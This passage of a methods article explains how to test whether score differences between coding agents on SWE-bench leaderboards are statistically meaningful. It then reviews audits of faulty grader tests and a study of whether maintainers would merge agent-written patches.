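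With one run per system, a lead of fewer than six issues can't be significant at the 0.05 level, even if the systems agree on every other issue. Five discordant issues that all favor one system give *p* = 0.063, and six give 0.031. On Verified, six issues are 1.2 points. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol are within four issues of each other there, so the test can't separate them, whichever issues each one resolved.

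### A confidence interval for the gain

A *p*-value alone doesn't tell readers how large the gain might be. For that they need a confidence interval. Score each issue +1 if only the new agent resolved it, -1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gain, and for *n* issues its standard error is:

**standard error = √[((b + c) ÷ n − ((c − b) ÷ n)²) ÷ n]**

In the example, the standard error is 1.56 points, which gives a 95% interval from about -0.1 to +6.1 points. The result is equally compatible with the new agent being no better than the old one and with it being six points better.

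Two scores can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use can mislead. On Pro V2, Dan and colleagues give Claude Opus 5 an interval of 98.4% to 99.8% and Kimi K3 one of 96.0% to 98.5%, which overlap slightly. Opus failed 4 issues and Kimi failed 16. Even if they had no failures in common, the discordant issues, which only one of them resolved, would split 16 to 4 in Opus's favor (*p* = 0.01), and any shared failures would make the split more lopsided. The difference would be significant if someone had planned this one comparison in advance.

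If each system made several runs, each issue has several results per system, so McNemar's test doesn't apply directly. Miller recommends averaging each system's results on each issue, subtracting one system's average from the other's, and calculating the standard error from these per-issue differences. This keeps the advantage of pairing and reduces the effect of chance variation between runs.

Wang shows how much the two steps can help. Two versions of a model were trained from the same starting point, and one scored higher on Verified throughout further training. An unpaired analysis did not detect a difference. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, still below the 1.96 threshold. Averaging each issue's results over five successive saved versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

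Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. On many benchmarks, including Verified, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For a score of 75% on 500 issues, that standard error is 1.9 points, so a gap has to be about 3.8 points to be statistically significant. Agents with neighboring scores in the leaderboard's top thirty have the same outcome on more issues than the rule assumes, so a gap of 3.1 points can be enough there.

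These calculations, like the standard error of a single score, are too optimistic if related issues tend to favor the same agent. Kotawala found an example in MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, where one model led another by 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to establish that lead. But the lead came mainly from a few subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. Miller gives a version of the paired standard error that accounts for related questions, but it can give only a rough answer for Verified, which has just 12 repositories.

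### Separable pairs on the SWE-bench leaderboards

Liu and colleagues applied the exact test to published results from 254 submissions on four sets of SWE-bench issues. A pair of submissions counts as separable if its *p* is below 0.05. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so their audit doesn't cover the systems that now score above 90%.

| Set | Issues | Range of the systems tested | Neighboring pairs | Separable pairs |
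|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 8.8 points | 29 | 0 |
| Lite | 299 | 21.1 | 29 | 0 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 18.3 | 11 | 0 |
| Full test set | 2,294 | 52.4 | 23 | 14 |

No two adjacent entries in Verified's top thirty had significantly different scores; the smallest *p* was 0.545. Entries up to five places apart didn't differ significantly either.

This result partly reflects how crowded the leaderboard is. The top thirty entries on Verified span 44 issues, so neighbors typically differ by one issue, and no test could separate them. On the full test set the typical gap is 42 issues, but this can't be attributed to the set's larger size alone, because its submissions also range from 0.2% to 52.6%. Comparing all 435 pairs in Verified's top thirty is fairer, and 194 of them (45%) are separable. If the thirty systems were equally good, chance would produce about 22 such pairs, so there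 must be real differences among them. The scores are enough to distinguish the top of the list from the bottom, but not to establish the order in between.

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest publishing tiers. They go down the ranking and compare each entry with the leader of the current tier. If the test can't separate the two, the entry joins the tier, and otherwise it starts a new one. This produces three tiers:

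| Tier | Systems | Fewest issues resolved | Most issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 382 | 396 |
| Second | 12 | 362 | 378 |
| Third | 10 | 352 | 359 |

After a correction for the large number of comparisons, only two tiers remain, with 19 and 11 systems.

Systems on either side of a tier boundary don't necessarily differ. The test can't distinguish the last system in the first tier, which resolved 382 issues, from the first system in the second tier, which resolved 378. It can distinguish the system that resolved 378 from the leader, which resolved 396. Being in the same tier also doesn't show that systems are equally good.

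*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) avoids such boundaries by giving each system a range of possible ranks. For each system, Neuhof and Benjamini count the competitors that are significantly better and those that are significantly worse, correcting for multiple comparisons. Among thirty systems, one with two significantly better competitors and ten significantly worse ones could rank anywhere from 3rd to 20th. Researchers sometimes get such ranges by resampling the data (the bootstrap) instead, but this works badly when systems are tied. In simulations with ties, bootstrap ranges contained the true rank 66% of the time, compared with 98% for Neuhof and Benjamini's method.

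### The effective number of issues

Liu and colleagues call the number of issues on which a group's results are not all the same its effective size. The 500 issues of Verified shrink quickly as the group gets more selective:

| Group | Resolved by all | Resolved by none | Effective number of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
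| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

For two systems, the effective number is simply *b* + *c*.

It shrinks because the leading systems mostly resolve the same issues. Liu and colleagues measure this with a nesting coefficient, the share of the weaker system's resolved issues that the stronger one also resolves. In the running example it is 352 ÷ 375, or 0.94. If the agents' successes were unrelated, it would be about 0.78, the stronger agent's resolved rate. Among the 16 leading submissions, the median was 0.935, compared with 0.774 expected from their scores alone. The weaker system therefore rarely resolves issues that the stronger one misses. Together, the top two resolve 414 issues, only 18 more than either does alone.

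This nesting only partly explains the lack of separable pairs, although Liu and colleagues blame it. If the old agent's successes were completely nested within the new agent's, all 15 discordant issues would favor the new agent and *p* would be far below 0.001. Pairs are hard to separate because of the remaining 6% or so, the 23 issues that the weaker agent resolves and the stronger one misses. With only four such issues, a lead of nine would be enough to separate the two agents. Some of these 23 issues may not reflect any difference in design, since two runs of a single system would also disagree on about 61 issues if its score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The leaderboard has only one run per submission, so the audit can't distinguish luck from lasting differences.

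Deleting the issues on which all agents agree widens the gaps between scores but does not make the ranking more certain. Suppose both agents in the example resolve the 285 issues that the whole top ten resolves and fail the 51 that none of them resolves. On the remaining 164 issues, the agents score 54.9% and 64.0%. The gap triples to 9.1 points, but *b* and *c* are still 23 and 38, so *p* is still 0.07. Liu and colleagues tried this on the real top thirty, keeping only the 209 issues that distinguish the top twenty. The range grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points and three neighboring pairs changed places, but none of the 29 pairs became separable. Deleting shared issues does save money on future runs.

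### How many issues would be enough

New issues do add power. If the agents in the example kept disagreeing on 12.2% of issues with a three-point gain, they would need about 520 issues for the lead to reach the significance threshold. But at that size, the test would still miss a real three-point gain about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the required number is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of discordant issues − gain²) ÷ gain²**

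With a discordant share of 0.122 and a gain of 0.03, this gives about 1,055 issues, roughly twice the size of Verified. Miller gets a similar figure from slightly different assumptions, 969 questions for a three-point difference, and recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

Testing smaller gaps quickly becomes impractical. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for neighboring systems at the top of Verified that aren't exactly tied, the set would typically have to be 52 times as large, or about 26,000 issues, to reach the threshold. This figure comes from a pair with 54 discordant issues and a lead of two. If those discordant issues split 60% to 40% instead, about 900 issues in total would be enough. New issues are therefore most useful if one system wins clearly more of them than the other. But benchmark builders shouldn't choose issues because a favored system wins them, since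 that would create the difference they want to measure.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A threshold of 0.05 allows a false alarm in up to 5% of comparisons between equally good systems. Over 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64%. Holm's method, published in 1979, keeps that chance at or below 5% for the whole group. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by the number of comparisons, the second by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first result of 0.05 or more, and only the comparisons before that point count as significant.

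Dan and colleagues made nine scaffold comparisons, three for each of three models. The two smallest *p*-values, both from Inkling's poor results in Pi, are below 0.001 and remain clearly significant when multiplied by nine and eight. The third smallest, Kimi K3's 0.035 for OpenCode against Pi, is significant by itself but not after it is multiplied by seven, which gives 0.24. A researcher who had planned only that one comparison could have used the original value. Researchers should therefore declare their comparisons before looking at the results.

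Bin and colleagues compared SWE-agent, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, and four of their 12 comparisons were significant after Holm's correction. In those four, SWE-agent beat mini-SWE-agent with both models on the 80-issue set and beat OpenHands with both models on SWE-bench Lite. Its lead of about three points over mini-SWE-agent on Lite was not significant after the correction. In the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduces the number of significantly different pairs from 194 to 41.

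A small experiment can fail to reach statistical significance even when the gap between two agents is large. *AgentBetta* (2026) compares a general-purpose agent with SWE-agent on eight Verified issues, with two runs each. SWE-agent resolved 75% and AgentBetta 6%. The uncorrected *p* for this 69-point gap was 0.031, but Holm's correction doubled it to 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% interval for SWE-agent's lead still starts at 37 points, so it would be odd to conclude that the two agents might be equally good. Holm's correction limits false positives across a group of tests, but with only eight issues it makes a significant result very hard to reach.

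Repeatedly testing a growing data set creates the same problem. An evaluator who adds issues and checks *p* after each batch, stopping when it falls below 0.05, will often find a difference that isn't there. Kotawala estimates that a test valid under continual checking needs about twice as many questions.

### Choosing the best variant on the test issues

Keeping the best of ten prompt versions inflates the reported gain and makes a false positive more likely. If none of the versions is really better than the baseline, the chance that the highest-scoring one appears significantly better can be as high as 25%, compared with 2.5% for a single version chosen in advance. Holm's method can correct the *p*-value if the team counts all ten versions, but the reported gain will still be inflated.

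Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, tested a tool that finds the likely location of a bug and passes a diagnosis to a repair agent. They ran it on Verified with five models in two scaffolds, once with all the diagnoses and once with the poor ones filtered out afterwards. The headline average gain of 5.95 points takes the better of the two versions in each of the ten settings. The paper also reports an average gain of 4.39 points for the unfiltered version, which is the fairer estimate because a user could actually run that version.

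The problem is worse for programs that search automatically for better scaffolds, because they can try dozens of versions. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), two search methods improved scaffolds on five benchmarks, but every chosen scaffold scored lower on new tasks than on the tasks used in the search, though the new tasks may have been harder in some cases. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) has more direct evidence. Ten repeat evaluations of the winning scaffolds for competition mathematics, on the original problems, gave lower scores than the search had reported, so luck had helped select them.

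Researchers can avoid this by setting some issues aside. *Bad Genius* (2026) divides the 51 Hard issues of Pro V2 into three groups of 10 for developing a scaffold and a sealed group of 21. The researchers open the sealed group only after fixing the final version of each scaffold, then run every issue five times. This gives a fair estimate, though they can detect only a large gain with 21 issues. With a single run per issue, a six-to-zero split between two scaffolds would already be a difference of 29 points.

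### No significant difference is not equality

A test can miss a real difference if the set of issues is too small or the runs are too noisy. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) therefore reports non-significant differences as inconclusive. In the three-point example, *p* = 0.07 would likewise not rule out that the new agent is better than the old one.

Showing that two systems are practically equal requires a different test. Researchers first declare an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and can claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. In the example, the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the agents would count as equivalent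 only if the researchers had declared a margin of at least 5.6 points, which few people who rank coding agents would accept.

A tie is not always enough to show that two systems are equivalent within a two-point margin. If two systems tied on Verified with 61 discordant issues, the interval for their difference would extend 2.6 points either way, which is too wide. The two leading submissions in the audit tied with 36 discordant issues, and their interval of just under two points either way would barely fit within the margin.

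Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such a test. If the systems are in fact equally good, the number of issues needed to show it 80% of the time is:

**n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of discordant issues ÷ margin²**

At a discordant share of 12.2%, the test needs about 840 issues for a three-point margin, about 1,890 for a two-point margin and about 7,540 for a one-point margin. It needs even more if one system is slightly better.

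Published claims that two models perform equally well rarely meet this standard. Singh checked 16 claims that a compressed language model performed about as well as the original, and none had a margin set in advance. Singh also found 145 comparisons in which two models had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of them, the models got different questions right.

Equivalence is easier to show when both systems score near the top of the scale, because they can differ on only a few issues. Claude Opus 5 fails four issues on Pro V2 and Claude Fable 5.1 fails six, so their results can differ on at most ten. Even if they differ on all ten, the 90% interval for Opus's lead runs from about -0.5 to +1.1 percentage points, within a two-point margin. But this result applies only to issues like those in V2, nearly all of which both systems resolve. The systems could still differ a great deal on harder issues.

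## Checking the grader for wrong verdicts

The grader only records whether a patch passes certain tests, which can reject a patch that fixes the issue or accept one that doesn't. Statistical tests on the scores don't account for these errors, because they treat every pass and fail as correct. If the errors affect one system more than the other, they may explain part of a three-point gain.

### One correct patch rejected, one wrong patch accepted

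Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In issue pylint-4551, a user wants these diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The maintainers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and their new tests import it by that name, which the issue doesn't mention. An agent that produced exactly the diagrams the user wanted but gave its function a different name would score zero, because the test file would stop with an import error before any test ran. OpenAI gives this issue as an example of tests that are too narrow.

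The opposite error happened with sympy-22714. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics. When a user created the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although neither was imaginary. The maintainers corrected the faulty check. An agent called CodeStory instead wrote a patch that skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The patch removed the error and passed the hidden tests, but SymPy would now also accept a point that has an imaginary coordinate. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) exposed the mistake with a new test that uses such a point.

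### How many issues have unfair tests

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of Verified covered the 138 issues that its o3 model did not resolve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They judged 82 of the 138 issues (59.4%) flawed. In about 49 of those 82, the tests required a particular implementation, as in pylint-4551. In about 26, the tests checked behavior that the description didn't specify. For example, the pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three separate bugs in one function. The agent's instructions describe only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

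The 82 issues make up 16.4% of Verified. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 issues. Their tests probably don't reject many correct patches, since o3 passed them consistently. But they may accept wrong ones, a problem that an audit of failures will rarely find.

An earlier report for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), gave a much lower estimate of the error rate, 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain read 40 of the 85 issues that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had resolved, and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole set. Including issues that only one or two of the five submissions had resolved raised it to 10%.

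Selection explains part of the difference. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 issues were invalid, that would be 48 issues, or 9.7% of Verified, which is within Brand and Denain's range. The remaining gap, from 48 to 82 issues, must come from how the reviewers judged the issues or from luck in which 40 issues Brand and Denain read. Luck alone is unlikely to explain it, because 82 of 138 is 59%, and the 95% interval around their 35% runs only from about 20% to 50%.

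Whether an issue counts as flawed depends on what a competent engineer should be able to infer. Brand and Denain counted one issue as invalid because its description mentioned only negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, which many engineers would have handled anyway. They were deliberately quick to call an issue invalid and thought a more forgiving standard would give a figure closer to 5%. OpenAI's reviewers still found a higher rate, perhaps because at least six people searched each issue for problems and any one of them could prompt a second check. Careful reviewers can disagree, since three engineers had approved each of these issues when OpenAI created Verified in 2024.

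For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI began its July 2026 audit with an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. It flagged 286 of the 731 public issues. AI agents then investigated each flagged issue several times, with access to the repository, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed each issue and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. The estimate of about 30% lies between the results of these two reviews:

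| Audit | Issues reviewed | Reviewers | Judged flawed | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 of 85 that five systems all failed | the researchers | 14 | 5–10%, extrapolated |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 failed at least sometimes | six or more engineers per issue | about 82 | at least 16.4% |
| OpenAI, Pro | 286 flagged by a filter | AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
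| OpenAI, Pro | the same 286 | five engineers per issue | 249 | 34.1% |

Models can pass some broken issues. The best score on Pro was 80.3%, which leaves 144 failures, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 issues that the agent review judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers did. It may have guessed or known what the tests required, but some of these issues have tests that are too lenient. Lenient tests were the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review found them in only 4.1%. The 30% estimate thus combines issues that make scores too low with issues that make them too high.

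### How Pro V2 repaired or removed 480 issues

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of Pro's 731 issues and removed 89. In the last main round, an AI agent compared each issue's instructions with its tests and reference patch. The team also ran four systems on every issue, and another model judged whether the system or the issue caused each failure. These checks flagged 200 issues. The second check caught 39 that the first missed, because some defects appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution that fails the tests.

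Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the flags and rejected them for 45 of the 200 issues. Their main rule was that the instructions must state any behavior that the hidden tests check, but not how the reference patch implements it. They didn't change tests to match the instructions. If the tests were defective, they usually removed the issue.

| Defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Removed |
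|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | rejects correct patches | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | rejects correct patches | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | rejects correct patches | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change | accepts wrong patches | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions reveal the solution | makes the issue too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Other | – | 15 | 6 |

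One repaired issue, from the security scanner Vuls, calls for a list of installed Mac applications. If an application's name was unreadable, the original instructions were to use its folder name. Two systems did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. No system had passed the original version. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems that attempted the issue passed.

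An issue from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, had the opposite problem. It asked for a new cache, but the tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. The engineers weren't writing new tests, so they removed the issue.

Dan and colleagues checked each repair to the instructions by having a second engineer solve the issue from the new text, without having seen the original version or the reference patch. They kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This blind re-implementation is a good check because someone who knows the reference patch can easily overlook a missing detail. It shows that the instructions contain enough information for one engineer to pass, but not that the tests accept every correct solution. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the other revision of Pro, tested its repairs with models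 instead, which is less convincing because a model that remembers the published fix can pass even if the instructions are still incomplete.

For 223 of the 480 repaired issues, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to make the grader run fewer irrelevant tests. The old grader may have given the right verdict on most of these, so the share of Pro's verdicts that were wrong could be lower than 66%. Lenient tests are harder to find than strict ones, because nobody investigates a patch that passes. Stricter tests might therefore reject some of Claude Opus 5's patches for the 638 issues it resolves on V2.

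### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for these patches by generating more tests. For each issue, GPT-4o chose where in the repository new tests should go and wrote them. The researchers ran the new tests on the reference patch and on every leaderboard patch that had passed the original tests. If a leaderboard patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. The tests cost about $1.60 per issue.

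The original tests were too weak for 26 issues in Verified and 23 in Lite. On the 26 Verified issues, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. In one issue from Seaborn, a plotting library, the original tests covered missing values in both *x* and *y*, but one agent's patch caused an error if only *x* had them.

Yu and colleagues also found mistakes in the code that read the test logs. If a Django test's name and result were on different lines, the code could record a comment as the test's name. Correcting this changed the lists of tests for 271 Verified issues and exposed 79 wrong patches, nearly all different from the 92 that the new tests caught. With the new tests and the corrected code, 169 patches on Verified and 176 on Lite no longer passed, and 11 of 45 systems on Verified and 18 of 44 on Lite changed rank. Systems on Verified lost fewer than four issues on average, or about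 0.75 percentage points. There were probably more wrong patches, because the method could only examine issues that at least one agent had resolved, and one model wrote all the new tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu found higher rates by examining three agents more closely. They first ran all of each repository's tests, not just the test files that SWE-bench's grader uses. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches broke something the maintainers had already written a test for, which lowered scores by 4.5 points.

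They then used a tool called PatchDiff to compare each passing patch with the reference patch. PatchDiff finds functions that use the changed code and prompts GPT-4o mini to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards tests with unstable results. It found a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the passing patches.

| Agent | Official score | After running all the repository's tests | After removing every patch that behaves differently |
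|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The last column is too strict, because a patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behavior. They estimated from this that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated scores by 6.4 points (their abstract gives 6.2). If many of the undecided patches were also wrong, the inflation would be much larger.

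These errors also affect the gap between agents. LearnByInteract leads OpenHands by 7.2 points officially and by 2.2 points when every differing patch is removed. If only 28.6% of each agent's differing patches were wrong, as in the sample of 77, the lead would be about 5.8 points.

In *AgentLens*, Microsoft researchers looked for lucky successes among 1,136 passing attempts by OpenHands, run with eight models on 47 Verified issues. They scored how the agent worked in each attempt, for example whether it tested its changes or kept repeating failed edits. They classified 10.7% of the successes as "Lucky Passes", with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Ranking the models by the quality of their successful attempts instead of their pass rate moved GPT-4o from eighth place to third.

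But a disorderly attempt can still produce a correct patch, so the 10.7% shouldn't be added to the estimates of wrong patches. The researchers attribute only 41 of the 122 Lucky Passes, or 3.6% of all successes, to partial fixes and gaps in the tests. They identified this group from signals in the logs, without testing the patches further.

### Rankings after removing flawed issues

Manual audits are slow, so *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for flaws in 168 benchmarks. The model read each task's instructions, environment and tests, and sometimes the logs of earlier attempts. It labeled flaws as major if they made the task unsolvable and as minor if an expert could work around them. An audit of 500 tasks without logs costs about $200 to $400.

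The audit seems fairly reliable on Verified. Human reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 sampled major findings, and the model flagged both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without seeing OpenAI's post. Across 12 benchmarks, however, reviewers fully agreed with only 73% of the major findings from audits without logs.

When the researchers removed every flagged issue from Verified, the average score rose by about 10 points. Much of this rise is expected, since agents often fail flawed issues. The changes in rank are more informative. The top three systems kept their places, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight. When the researchers removed only the issues with major flaws, most systems moved by two places or fewer.

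Some systems' ranks depend heavily on which issues are removed. Warp, which was 11th among the audited submissions, rises to 4th if all flagged issues are removed but falls to 15th if only those with major flaws are. Ranks shift this much mainly because the systems were already almost tied. With all flagged issues removed, the systems from 4th to 15th place are only 0.8 points apart, or three or four issues.

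### How wrong verdicts change a gap

Let *q* be the share of issues for which a system writes a correct patch. Suppose the grader rejects a share *f* of correct patches and accepts a share *g* of wrong ones. The resolved rate then consists of the correct patches that pass and the wrong patches that pass:

**resolved rate = q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × g = g + q × (1 − f − g)**

If *f* and *g* are the same for two systems, the separate *g* cancels when we subtract one rate from the other:

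**measured gap = true gap × (1 − f − g)**

For example, suppose two agents really fix 75% and 78% of the issues, and the grader rejects 5% of correct patches and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The agents will score 73.75% and 76.3%, so the true gap of 3 points is measured as 2.55 points. If the agents still disagree on 12.2% of issues, detecting this smaller gap 80% of the time takes about 1,460 issues instead of 1,055.

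The audits give a rough idea of how large the error rates could be. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that wrong patches passed on 6.4% of issues. The three agents failed another 41.5% on average. If all the failed patches were wrong, the grader accepted 6.4 out of every 47.9 wrong patches, so *g* is about 13%. A pessimistic figure for *f* is 16%, which assumes that the grader rejects every correct patch on OpenAI's 82 flawed issues. If these error rates applied equally to two systems, a true gap of 3 points would appear as about 2.1. The errors could then hide a real gain, but they couldn't create one or reverse the order of the systems.

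Unequal error rates can do both. If two systems fix the same share of issues, *q*, the false gap in favor of the second is:

**false gap = q × (f₁ − f₂) + (1 − q) × (g₂ − g₁)**

Suppose two agents each fix 75% of the issues. If the grader rejects 6% of the first agent's correct patches but only 2% of the second's, the second appears 3 points better. For wrongly accepted patches to create the same gap, the grader's acceptance rates for the two agents' wrong patches would have to differ by 12 percentage points, for example 5% and 17%, because each agent produces three times as many correct patches as wrong ones. Among strong systems, a small difference in how often the grader rejects correct patches can therefore create a gap as large as a typical reported gain.

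Wrong verdicts seem to have decided first place on the Verified leaderboard in December 2024. Amazon Q Developer led with 55.0%, and another agent, devlo, had 54.2%. Yu and colleagues found that seven of Amazon's passing patches and three of devlo's were wrong. Without those patches, the two agents tie at 268 resolved issues, or 53.6%.

The two error rates can differ between agents. A model that remembers the maintainers' code can supply a function name that the issue never mentions, so narrow tests reject fewer of its patches. In SWE-Bench Pro, the old grader failed in 44 runs because an agent had edited the same test data as the hidden tests. For at least one issue, every correct patch had to make such an edit. Extra changes caused the errors in 8 of the 22 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu found to be certainly wrong, and one scaffold may lead a model to edit more files than another scaffold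 would.

### Checking a reported gain

An evaluator with limited time should start with the discordant issues. In the earlier example with scores of 75% and 78%, the new agent won 38 of these and the old one 23. Two reviewers can compare both patches for each issue with the description and the reference patch, without knowing which agent wrote which. Suppose they find that both patches were wrong in six of the new agent's 38 wins and two of the old agent's 23. Removing these leaves 32 and 21 wins, so the gain falls from 3.0 to 2.2 points and *p* rises from 0.07 to about 0.17.

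The reviewers have to examine both agents' wins. If they looked only at the 23 issues that the new agent lost and removed eight because their tests were unfair, the count would become 38 to 15 and *p* would fall below 0.01. Each removal might be justified, but the new agent's wins could include just as many flawed issues.

The next step is to regrade every passing patch from both agents with stronger tests, including patches for issues that both resolved. If one of those two patches is wrong, the issue becomes discordant. The repository's full test suite, without the tests that only check coding style, is a good starting point. Generated tests can find more errors, but Brand and Denain point out that such tests may check for arbitrary details of the reference patch and so reject correct alternatives. Reviewers should therefore keep a new test only if the issue or the project's existing behavior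 clearly requires what it checks.

If the grader rejects a correct patch, stronger tests won't correct the verdict. If the grading program was at fault, the evaluator can fix it and regrade the saved patches. If the instructions left out a requirement, the evaluator has to add it and run both agents again, because the text they work from has changed. Otherwise, the evaluator should exclude the issue for both agents.

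The evaluator can then report scores on both the full set and the cleaned subset. The evaluator should fix the rule for removing issues before anyone calculates its effect, because a different filter can change how the agents rank, as it did for Warp. The cleaned subset also has fewer issues, so a wider gap there isn't automatically stronger evidence. If the new agent leads by three points on the full set and by one on the cleaned subset, readers should doubt the original gain even if neither difference is significant.

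*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes making such disclosures standard under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Each score should come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluators did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail should include both scores. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

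There is a strong case for publishing audit labels for individual issues, because a general warning about flawed issues doesn't tell readers which scores to distrust. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the results of its two audits but not these labels. As a result, nobody else can recalculate the Verified scores without the 82 flawed issues or check whether one agent's lead over another depends on them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues released every finding with its evidence, partly so that others could challenge anyone who removes issues selectively to raise a score.

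One drawback of a public audit trail is that a list of the function names that hidden tests require would help future models pass those tests if it ended up in their training data. Adding the missing requirements to the instructions, as Dan and colleagues did, reduces this problem because every agent then gets the same information.

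## What a higher resolved rate says about useful work

Even an error-free grader would show only that a patch does what the tests check. Maintainers also care how the code is written, and companies care whether an agent can handle their own code at a reasonable price. A three-point gain on a benchmark may therefore bring a smaller gain in practice, or none.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

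In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a fairly direct test. It recruited four active maintainers of repositories in Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 issues. Two maintainers were from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (software testing). The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

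The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub without knowing who had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR made the review slightly easier for the agents by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Merge rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below the grader's scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. These gaps imply that the models passed the grader on about 58% of issues and that the maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23%, or 33%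 after the adjustment.

The adjustment is rather uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human patches could easily be 55% or 81%, which would make the gap about 16 or 30 points. Even 16 points is far more than the gains developers usually announce.

Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so weak tests explain part of the gap. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

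METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the grader. It checked failing patches on 27 issues and found that the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one. METR didn't choose these patches at random, but correcting for this error rate hardly changed the results.

The agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as human contributors usually do. An agent could probably fix many of the style problems in one more round, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers also lacked the project's usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. All the agents ran in one scaffold, and the newest model dates from September 2025, so the results may not hold for current systems.

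### Whether a gain carries over to merges

METR's comparisons between models suggest that only some gains in resolved rate come with more merged patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches merged than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in line with its higher score. The maintainers then reviewed 51 passing patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60 from Claude 4 Opus, but the merge rate barely rose. The change was mostly from patches that failed the tests to patches that passed them but failed review for poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had only three more passing patches than Claude 4 Opus, and its improvement was mainly in code quality, which the resolved rate doesn't measure.

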